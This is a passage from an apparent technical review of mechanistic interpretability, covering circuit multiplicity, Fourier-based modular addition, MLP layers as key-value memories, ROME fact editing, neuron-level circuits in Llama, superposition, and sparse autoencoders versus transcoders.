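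Another solver's post, *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD*, describes matching the pieces using a much noisier score, also computed from the weights alone. A matrix's true partner typically ranked 12th out of 48. But each matrix can belong to only one pair, and the one-to-one assignment with the best total score matched all 48 pairs correctly.

Putting the blocks in order required the data. The first solver roughly ordered the blocks by the average size of their outputs on the examples, then swapped neighbouring blocks whenever this reduced the prediction error, until the error reached zero. Sorting the blocks by the size of their output weights, which needs no data, also gave a usable starting order. That order's initial error was about twice as large, but it needed fewer rounds of swaps.

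Rescaling the ReLU neurons would not have affected the matching step, because it doesn't change the dot products. But it could have ruined the starting order, which was based on the size of the weights, without changing any of the network's predictions. That order worked because training had left a pattern in the weight sizes, and the network's function doesn't guarantee such a pattern.

### Strong connections and active connections

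*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compares the connections that look strong in a language model's weights with those that carry large contributions on a particular text. It uses transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP block using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream and writes to it as a neuron does, so its contribution to a later feature is its activation on the text multiplied by a fixed direct connection, as in the earlier formula for neurons.

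A feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B is active on forms of the word "all". On the prompt "The team completed all", two of its strongest fixed connections, to features in layers 18 and 16, also carried large contributions, so the weights were a correct guide for these two connections.

The feature's direct connections to tokens were much less helpful. The strongest were to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which are unrelated to "all", and none of these tokens activated the feature when the model ran on it alone. On the prompt, the largest contributions to the feature came from the token "all" itself (8.91) and the layer-18 feature (8.03). The layer-18 feature was easier to understand from its weights, since its strongest token connections included "All", "all" and "ALL". On the prompt, the token "all" contributed 60.67 to it, about seven times as much as the next source.

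The weights therefore described one feature well and the other badly, and only running the model showed which was which. The odd tokens probably come from accidental connections, like the one from "IN" to "utions" in the tiny language model described earlier.

This was one feature on one prompt, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a more general method on the same idea. It uses the weights to suggest tokens that might activate a feature, runs the model on each token alone and keeps those that do activate it. This gave a description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. Many of the others seem to depend on context. For example, a feature in layer 3 of Gemma is active on code for drawing graphs. The weights show a strong connection to it from an earlier feature that responds to "plots", but that word alone doesn't activate it, so the weights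 aren't enough to tell when the model uses the connection.

Activations can also mislead. A feature in layer 21 mainly makes the model continue with phrases such as "the basis of", but its activations on words such as "on" suggest that it simply detects those words. Another feature, in layer 12, responds to things the text has already mentioned or introduces with words such as "the" or "this". The words it was active on had no obvious common theme, and the researchers found this pattern by tracing which earlier tokens contributed to its activation.

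### Does full access give a single explanation?

Someone with all the weights and activations can calculate exactly what a network does on any input. An explanation has to be shorter than that calculation, and there may be more than one way to shorten it.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to check almost every possible explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned exclusive-or. They used the field's two main strategies to look for explanations in the form of logic gates, such as "and" and "or".

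The first strategy starts by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour without the rest. The researchers tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly. In each one, they then looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations and with the gates before it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

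The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry it out. As a test, the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with those from another input and checked that the output changed as it would if the neurons carried out the algorithm. Although they tried only two algorithms, they found 159 ways of assigning one or the other to neurons in the network, each of which passed every test.

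In the hand-built exclusive-or network, a neuron's activations can be read in more than one way. The first hidden neuron has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs. If 0 counts as "false" and the other values as "true", the neuron computes "or". If only 2 counts as "true", it computes "and". The second reading can be ruled out here because both hidden neurons would then compute "and", and no gate could produce exclusive-or from them. A larger network has more neurons to combine, so more of the readings remain possible.

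When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These numbers probably exaggerate the disagreement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that if a circuit doesn't have to be as small as possible, anyone can make a new one by adding a part that has no effect on the output. Many of the 85 circuits may differ only in such parts. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove some of them, but Méloux and colleagues report that this still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a circuit that gives a completely different account.

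A second weakness is that a circuit can work on its own even if the full network doesn't rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which an explanation must also justify leaving out the rest of the network. This would probably rule out many candidates, though the researchers didn't test how many.

Networks that learn a single logic gate also have a lot of spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but only up to four gates. They trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Size doesn't seem to remove the problem, but nobody can count all the explanations of a language model to see whether the problem is better or worse there.

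The evidence from larger models is mixed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a sequence of tokens, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the groups shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the circuits are interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism. They also trained small networks to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. But their circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the results don't show whether individual neurons do different things. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026)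 reports that circuits obtained by varying the method of analysis were not interchangeable.

Yavuz found a similar ambiguity among neurons in three language models. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the right answer is Scar. When Yavuz gave 12 neurons the activations they had on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the models preferred Simba. This kind of switch occurred in 28 cases. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons to see how many were needed. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common were each enough to switch the answer, so it would be wrong to call either group the sole cause.

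Simple arithmetic explains much of why many different groups of neurons can each switch the answer. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 and each of 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 1. Any four of them will switch the answer, so there are 495 such groups of four, but only one list of 12 effects. In practice, adding up the neurons' separate effects predicted most of the variation between subsets, although a group's effect was usually about 20% smaller than the sum. Separate groups that could each switch the answer were also more common when the right answer had a small lead, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for a small lead after seeing some of the results. Each neuron's contribution can therefore be well defined even when many different groups could be named as responsible.

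Looking inside networks also reveals differences that don't show up in their behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 networks that learned to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, which extends exclusive-or to longer inputs. All 30 were always right, but the smallest group of neurons that carried the answer had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

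Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. On that view, the choice between two explanations matters only where their predictions differ, and the way to choose is to find such a case. "It computes MD5" and "it computes MD5 for texts of up to 32 characters" fitted Jane Street's network equally well until Alex tried a longer text.

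## What has reading both shown in trained networks?

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining a trained network when studying small models that do arithmetic. In language models, they have traced particular answers to small groups of neurons, but each trace covers a tiny part of what the model can do.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and a stream of 128 numbers. It learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

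The network soon got every training pair right while still failing on most others. Its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". By then the network must have learned something more general than a list of answers.

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found places the 113 numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock, so that adding numbers means adding angles. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network then works in three steps:

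1. The token vectors supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the MLP block combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights give every possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The third step needs only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each answer. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

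With a single frequency, some wrong answers score nearly as well as the right one. At k = 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a turn, so an answer that is off by 8 is off by 112/113 of a turn, which is almost a full circle. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores from five frequencies. The table shows the totals if all five count equally.

| Frequency k | Right answer | Answer off by 8 |
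|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 |

### The evidence from weights and activations

Nanda and colleagues found the first clues in the weights. They used a Fourier transform to break down into waves the way the entries of the token vectors change across the numbers 0 to 112. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, whereas a random table of weights would need all 56. The rest of the network made significant use of five of those six.

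Multiplying the MLP block's output weights by the output matrix gives the direct connections from the 512 neurons to the 113 answers. This table of 57,856 numbers is almost entirely a combination of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Subtracting them leaves a remainder with less than 0.55% of the table's original magnitude.

So the output layer reads ten weighted sums of the neurons' activations and pairs each with a wave over the possible answers. To find out what the ten sums contain, Nanda and colleagues needed the activations. For the cosine at frequency 14, the sum came to

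44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

plus smaller terms, which is close to 44.1 cos(w(a + b)), as the second step of the algorithm requires. In all ten cases, a single term of this kind explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. Most individual neurons also used only one frequency, and their outgoing weights used the same one.

Nanda and colleagues used ablation to test whether the network depends on these waves. Removing the five frequencies cut performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They also replaced the network's output scores with the formula from the third step, using one fitted constant per frequency. On pairs outside the training set, the formula had a loss of 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the network. The network's departures from the algorithm therefore seem to be mostly noise.

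The explanation also accounted for the delayed jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss during training with only the five frequencies present, and again with those five removed. The measurements showed that the network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circle algorithm while the memorised answers still interfered with it. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, had removed the memorised answers. From accuracy alone, the network would have seemed to discover the algorithm suddenly.

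### Does every network add this way?

The analysis worked because Fourier waves suit addition modulo a number. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but earlier analyses of these networks found every frequency at once, which made their algorithm look much messier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this messy appearance to the choice of transform.

Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except zero is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Once the analysis orders the numbers by their exponents, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clear groups. This structure was already in the weights, but the wrong transform hid it.

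Networks can also add on a circle in more than one way. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Zhong and colleagues found two circuits, which they named Clock and Pizza. The Clock adds the two angles, as above. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle. Their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at half the summed angle, so it still indicates the answer. When the two points are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak. Some networks contain both circuits.

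*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) claimed that the algorithm also applies to other operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list. But according to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and others later found a different kind of circuit in networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions.

McCracken and colleagues propose a description that covers all of these networks. It builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The prime 113 has no such factors, but frequency 14 has a similar effect. Numbers that are 8 apart get almost equal scores at this frequency, which narrows the answer down to a group such as 10, 18 and 26. Other frequencies narrow it down to other groups, and the answer is where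 the groups overlap.

This account also explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.4 ahead of every other when the modulus is 113. For a modulus 100 times as large, eight frequencies have at least a 50% chance of a lead above 0.8. The proof assumes that each neuron follows a single wave, and this assumption fitted the MLPs and transformers they trained, which had one to four layers.

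This description leaves out how the network combines the two inputs, so Clock and Pizza count as the same algorithm under it. Whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on how detailed the description is. Even at the finer level, the trigonometric identities are not limited to one architecture. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

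### Dense layers as memories

Researchers studying a language model have no known piece of mathematics to guide their search. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) instead compared what each neuron detects with what it writes. They treated the layer as a memory, as described earlier, with a neuron's input weights as its key and its output weights as its value.

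Any MLP block fits this description, so calling it a memory is partly a choice of words. But it takes evidence to show that the keys match recognisable patterns in text and that the values hold suitable continuations.

Geva and colleagues studied a model with 16 layers of 4,096 ReLU neurons, trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons from each layer and collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

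The human judges found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the examples. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Up to layer 9, a neuron's examples mostly shared words, and from layer 10 they more often shared a topic. A test without human judges supported this. Removing the last word of an example changed the activation more than removing the first, but removing the last word had less effect in the upper layers.

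The patterns are weaker evidence than they seem, because only one student judged each neuron and there was no comparison with random directions. In the BERT study described above, annotators found patterns in 82% of groups from random directions. An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also means many of these neurons respond to several things.

For the values, Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection to find the token that each neuron's output weights raise most, then checked whether it was the actual next token in the neuron's top example. Almost no neurons matched in layers 1 to 10, but the share of matches rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. A random pick from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would match 0.0004% of the time. This baseline is easy to beat because a few common words make up much of any text, but the gap is large enough that the upper layers probably do store some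 continuations.

Agreement was much better for some neurons. For one whose output weights favoured "part", the next word was "part" in 92% of its top 50 examples, including "owing in large part". But for 54 of the 100 neurons whose output weights most strongly favoured one token, that token never came next in the neuron's top 50 examples.

### How the memories combine

Most predictions don't come from a single neuron. On 4,000 new pieces of text, between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer (roughly 400 to 2,000) were active. In every layer, the block's top token matched no individual neuron's top token in at least about 68% of cases. The table shows how this can happen with two neurons.

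| | *cat* | *dog* | *bird* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron adds | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Second neuron adds | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Neither neuron favours *dog*, but their sum does. The cases where some neuron did agree with the block were often easy predictions. In 60% of them the token was a very common word such as "the", and in 43% the text so far had fewer than five tokens.

The MLP blocks combine with the residual stream in a similar way. The stream's top-scoring token usually stayed the same after a block added its output, even though the block's top-scoring token was different. When the stream's top token did change, it rarely became the block's top token and was more often a third token.

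These results support a modest version of the memory idea, in which neurons detect patterns and those in the upper layers help promote likely next tokens. They don't show that each neuron stores one fact. The measured model used ReLU, so the results don't cover neurons that can subtract their values, such as gated ones.

### Can researchers find and replace a fact?

If the MLP blocks store facts, we should be able to find a stored fact and change it. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the memory idea. In Geva and colleagues' version, each neuron has its own key. In Meng and colleagues' version, the key is the layer's whole list of activations, and the matrix W_out maps keys to values.

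The second version leads to an editing method called ROME. Let k be a layer's activations for the subject of a fact, and v the vector that would make the model give the new answer. ROME changes the output matrix to

W_new = W_out + (v − W_out k) qᵀ / (qᵀk)

where qᵀk is the dot product of q and k, and q adjusts k for how activations usually vary together. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. For any other list of activations k′, the output changes in proportion to qᵀk′, so facts with similar activations can change too.

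Benz and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 XL, which correctly continues "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". Before the edit, a related token, "Cape", first entered the model's ten most likely tokens at layer 39, and "South" took first place at layer 42. They then edited layer 17 to make the answer "Germany". The edit worked, but "Germany" was already in first place at layer 24, so the model evidently did not process the new fact like one it had learned in training.

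Locating a fact was also unreliable. Benz and colleagues used causal tracing, a method for finding the layer whose activations matter most for an answer. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the result was layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Another edit, which changed China's location to Antarctica, raised the model's perplexity on unrelated text fiftyfold. In that case, both the divisor qᵀk and the size of the weight change were far outside their normal ranges.

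These results come from a few prompts hand-picked to demonstrate a tool, and the problem may lie in causal tracing rather than in the memory idea. They are mainly evidence against the idea that a fact is stored in one place. Both these results and what Geva and colleagues found about how neurons combine are consistent with a fact being spread over many neurons in several layers.

### How to score a circuit

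Another approach is to choose a behaviour and ask which neurons produce it. Arora and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B for agreement between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They measured how far the score of the right verb form exceeded the score of the wrong one. Call this lead m, and consider it in four conditions:

- m_full, in the unchanged model
- m_none, with every neuron's activation replaced by its average
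- m_circuit, with only the circuit's neurons keeping their real activations
- m_rest, with only the neurons outside the circuit keeping theirs.

Two scores then describe the circuit:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the full model's lead on its own, and a completeness of 0, because the remaining neurons reproduce none of it without the circuit. Despite the name, lower completeness is better. Suppose the lead is 5 in the full model and 1 with every neuron set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 4.6 and the remaining neurons alone give 1.2, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.05.

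The second score matters because different neurons can do the same job. In the earlier example, either of two neurons could keep a third one off. A circuit with only one of them would have a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness would also be 1, since the other neuron would still keep the third one off.

### Choosing the neurons

Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would be slow, so Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect from a derivative:

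score = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a

Here, a is the neuron's activation on the sentence, and a′ is its activation on a matching sentence whose subject is singular instead of plural, or the reverse. If there is no matching sentence, a′ is zero. Computing the scores for all neurons takes one forward and one backward pass.

The derivative can mislead because it describes only very small changes. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several steps between a′ and a. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed for the current input. It holds constant the number that RMSNorm divides by, the attention weights, and the multiplier σ(z) in SiLU. When z = 2, for example, SiLU becomes multiplication by 0.88.

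RelP uses one more rule for the product inside a gated neuron. If a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, its output is 6. The derivative with respect to the first factor is 3, so that factor gets a score of 2 × 3 = 6, and the second factor also gets 6. These scores add up to 12, twice the output, so RelP halves each of them.

RelP uses this simplified model only to choose neurons. Arora and colleagues tested the chosen circuits in the real model, on sentences they had not used to choose the neurons. About 200 neurons, fewer than integrated gradients needed, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Learned features from sparse autoencoders did about equally well.

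The figure of 200 counts the same neuron separately at each token position. The circuit contains only what distinguishes singular from plural, because the other neurons keep their average activations, which leaves everything else needed to produce a verb in place.

The neurons in a larger, 500-neuron circuit also had plausible roles. Neurons at the subject were mostly in the middle layers and encoded whether it was singular or plural. Neurons at the last word before the verb were mostly in the late layers and favoured one verb form over the other. One neuron in layer 17 was active on plural nouns in several languages.

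The connections between neurons are harder to reduce. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues scored each pair by how much of the output passes directly from the earlier neuron to the later one. They report a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 connections. They describe these as 10% of the candidates, but they also give the number of candidates as up to 500,000, which would make the share 20%. Either way, the circuit has too many connections to follow by hand.

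### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues next asked the chat version of the model, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", a person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas, and the researchers wanted to know whether the model does too.

RelP picked out 257 neurons. From these, the researchers chose 23 whose automatic descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups. They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4.

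| Group | Neurons | Layers | Steering changed the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Yes |

The changes matched the groups' supposed roles. For instance, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. We would expect this if these two neurons help carry the intermediate step.

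Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found the same six groups in a different model, using learned features instead of neurons. Arora and colleagues call the match striking, but it is less so because they selected the neurons by hand after those categories had been published. Their account doesn't cover the other 234 neurons. The "state" group may be irrelevant, or other neurons may compensate when it changes.

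The clearest result concerns a single neuron, number 8,079 in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group. On most of the 50 such questions tested, varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Since "Texas" does not appear in the question, the model must have had the state available internally.

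Arora and colleagues had first removed 12 neurons by hand. These appeared in every circuit, at many token positions, because they are always active. The scoring method partly explains this. When there is no matching sentence, a neuron's score is its whole activation times the derivative, so even a constant activation can score highly. A matching sentence would replace the activation with the difference a − a′, which would be close to zero for these neurons. Leaving them out makes the circuit easier to read, but the model may still depend on them, much as it depends on a bias.

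### Neurons that do arithmetic

Arora and colleagues used the same method to find neurons for ordinary addition. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose scores depended on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one for each of the ten digits. The best neuron for answers ending in 1, in layer 21, scored higher on a random sum with that ending than on a random sum with a different ending 99.9% of the time.

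With so many neurons to choose from, some might fit by chance, so the researchers also looked for neurons that followed the remainder after dividing by other numbers from 2 to 9. They found only two clear cases, one for 2 and one for 5, which both divide 10. No neuron followed the remainder for 3 or 7. The automatic descriptions would not have led anyone to the last-digit neurons. For example, the description of the neuron for answers ending in 1 was about the word "and" before lists.

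Nikankin and colleagues had earlier suggested that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each promote answers that fit a simple pattern, such as a range or a last digit, and the right answer gets the most support. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether the same neurons do this when a problem is written as symbols, as Python code or as a short story.

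They studied three Llama models, and describe Llama-3-8B in the most detail. For each format, they ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards, first by a derivative and then by the effect of replacing each promising neuron's activation with its activation on a different problem. The three rankings agreed best on the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer.

To test the shared neurons, Naganna and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other late-layer neurons with their averages. The model added and subtracted nearly as well as normal once the researchers drew the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 in each layer. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing only the shared neurons did much more damage than removing the same number of random ones. Attention and the first 16 layers stayed intact, so these neurons are enough only for the last part of the calculation.

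One experiment used problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. The researchers copied the shared neurons' activations at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations had almost no effect.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses one circuit for all formats, and that errors come from the state the circuit is in. The copying experiment is weaker support for this than it appears from the percentages, because the copied activations probably already contained the answer. They came from a successful run, and from layer 19 onwards a linear probe could read the answer from the stream more than half the time. The experiment shows that the shared neurons can deliver an answer in any format, but the original error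 could still have arisen earlier, for example when the model picked the numbers out of the story.

The shared neurons also don't behave identically in each format. When Naganna and colleagues sorted them by the patterns they respond to, only 54% of the addition neurons fell into exactly the same categories in all three formats, as did 20% to 25% of the neurons for the other operations. Partial agreement was much higher, since a neuron can belong to several categories at once.

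It is also unclear how much a bag of heuristics differs from the circle algorithm. Naganna and colleagues list several rival accounts, including the one in Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 7 can be read as a simple rule about last digits or as one point on a circle with ten positions.

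## Are single neurons the right units to read?

Many neurons are polysemantic, which makes them awkward units to read. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, so describing it requires a list. Some neurons match a single clear feature of the input, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that this seems to be rare in large language models.

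The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more features to store than neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions. Each feature then involves many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features. The activation function makes the neurons' axes special, but it doesn't force the features to line up with them.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network must store three features, each either 0 or 1, in two numbers. It can give them directions 120° apart:

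f₁ = (1, 0)

f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The stored vector h is the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and applies ReLU. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) writes this as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the columns of W are the directions. The bias b is zero here.

| Active features | h | Dot products | After ReLU |
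|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and the output is exactly right. When two are active, each appears at half strength, and when all three are active, their directions cancel and the output is zero.

The network could instead give two features an axis each, drop the third and always output its average. If each feature is independently active with probability p, dropping one gives an average squared error of p(1 − p), while superposition gives 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Superposition has the lower error when p is below 1/3. At p = 0.01 its error is about 65 times smaller, because only 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. At p = 0.5 its error is more than twice that of dropping a feature.

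*Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often the features were active. Five evenly spaced directions are 72° apart, so when only the first feature is active, the outputs before ReLU are (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). ReLU removes the negative values but leaves the two 0.31s. Adding a bias of −0.31 removes those too, but lowers the active feature to 0.69. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that rare features suit superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

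Superposition makes single weights hard to interpret. In the three-feature network, a later neuron that detects feature 2 has input weights (−0.5, 0.87). Its first weight contributes 0.25 when either feature 2 or feature 3 is active. Only the second weight's contribution differs between them, at 0.75 for feature 2 and −0.75 for feature 3. The neuron also has a connection of −0.5 to each of features 1 and 3 that serves no purpose, much like the accidental connections between tokens described earlier.

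Toy networks clearly store features this way, but superposition is still a hypothesis for language models. Researchers have proposed several units to read instead of neurons. For each one, the table shows how people find it and the largest language models in the studies discussed below.

| Unit | What finding it requires | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Learned feature | Activations | Claude 3 Sonnet (size unpublished) |
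| Single neuron | Activations, and weights for its connections | Gemma 2 9B |
| Neuron or weight in a sparse network | Both | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Eigenvector of a bilinear layer | Weights and an output direction, which usually comes from activations | 335 million weights |
| Part of a weight matrix | Both | All of GPT-2 small, one matrix of Qwen-3-8B |

### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the activations. It has two layers of its own:

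z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the vector of activations, z is a much longer list of feature activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

which is the objective in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025). The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features.

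For the network with three features, suppose an SAE uses the three directions as both encoder and decoder. It turns h = (1, 0) into z = (1, 0, 0) and reconstructs h exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both active, z is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the reconstruction is half of h. The penalty also shrinks active features. For a single active feature of strength 1, the loss (1 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so λ = 0.2 shrinks the feature to 0.9. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes variants that avoid this shrinkage by directly limiting how many features can be active.

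The main advantage of learned features over neurons is that they are easier to describe. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares the two in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2024. Researchers inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. A larger comparison, with 100 of each, also found the features significantly more interpretable.

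An SAE's reconstruction is incomplete, however. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs explained 70% of the variance in an MLP block's output in Gemma 2 2B and 59% in Llama 3.1 8B. Reading only the features therefore misses whatever the model does with the unexplained variance.

An SAE also doesn't show how the weights compute a feature. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that a feature usually combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing it back through an MLP block can therefore produce an unmanageably large circuit.

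Transcoders avoid this by replacing the block. A transcoder has the same two layers as an SAE, but it learns to predict the block's output from its input. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the reconstruction term as ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². Replacing the block in this way gives transcoder features the fixed direct connections described earlier. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights. The transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness to the model and ease of interpretation.

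But a transcoder's weights are not the model's weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it hard to use the transcoder's features to edit the model precisely, or to predict how the model will behave on a different kind of text. A transcoder's output also differs from the block's. In the same Gemma layer, the transcoder explained 64% of the variance in the block's output.

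### Neurons after all

Ye and colleagues tested whether neurons are much worse than learned features. They ran both through SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs, treating each neuron's activation as a feature and its output weights as the feature's direction. They also tested a version that keeps only the ten largest neuron activations for each token, and neurons from untrained networks.

The description score works much like the earlier scores for neuron descriptions, except that the language model predicts only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. The table shows results for a middle layer of each model.

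| | Description score, Gemma 2 2B | Description score, Llama 3.1 8B | Variance explained, Gemma / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.78 | 0.82 | 70% / 59% |
| Transcoder | 0.79 | not tested | 64% / not tested |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 | 100% / 100% |
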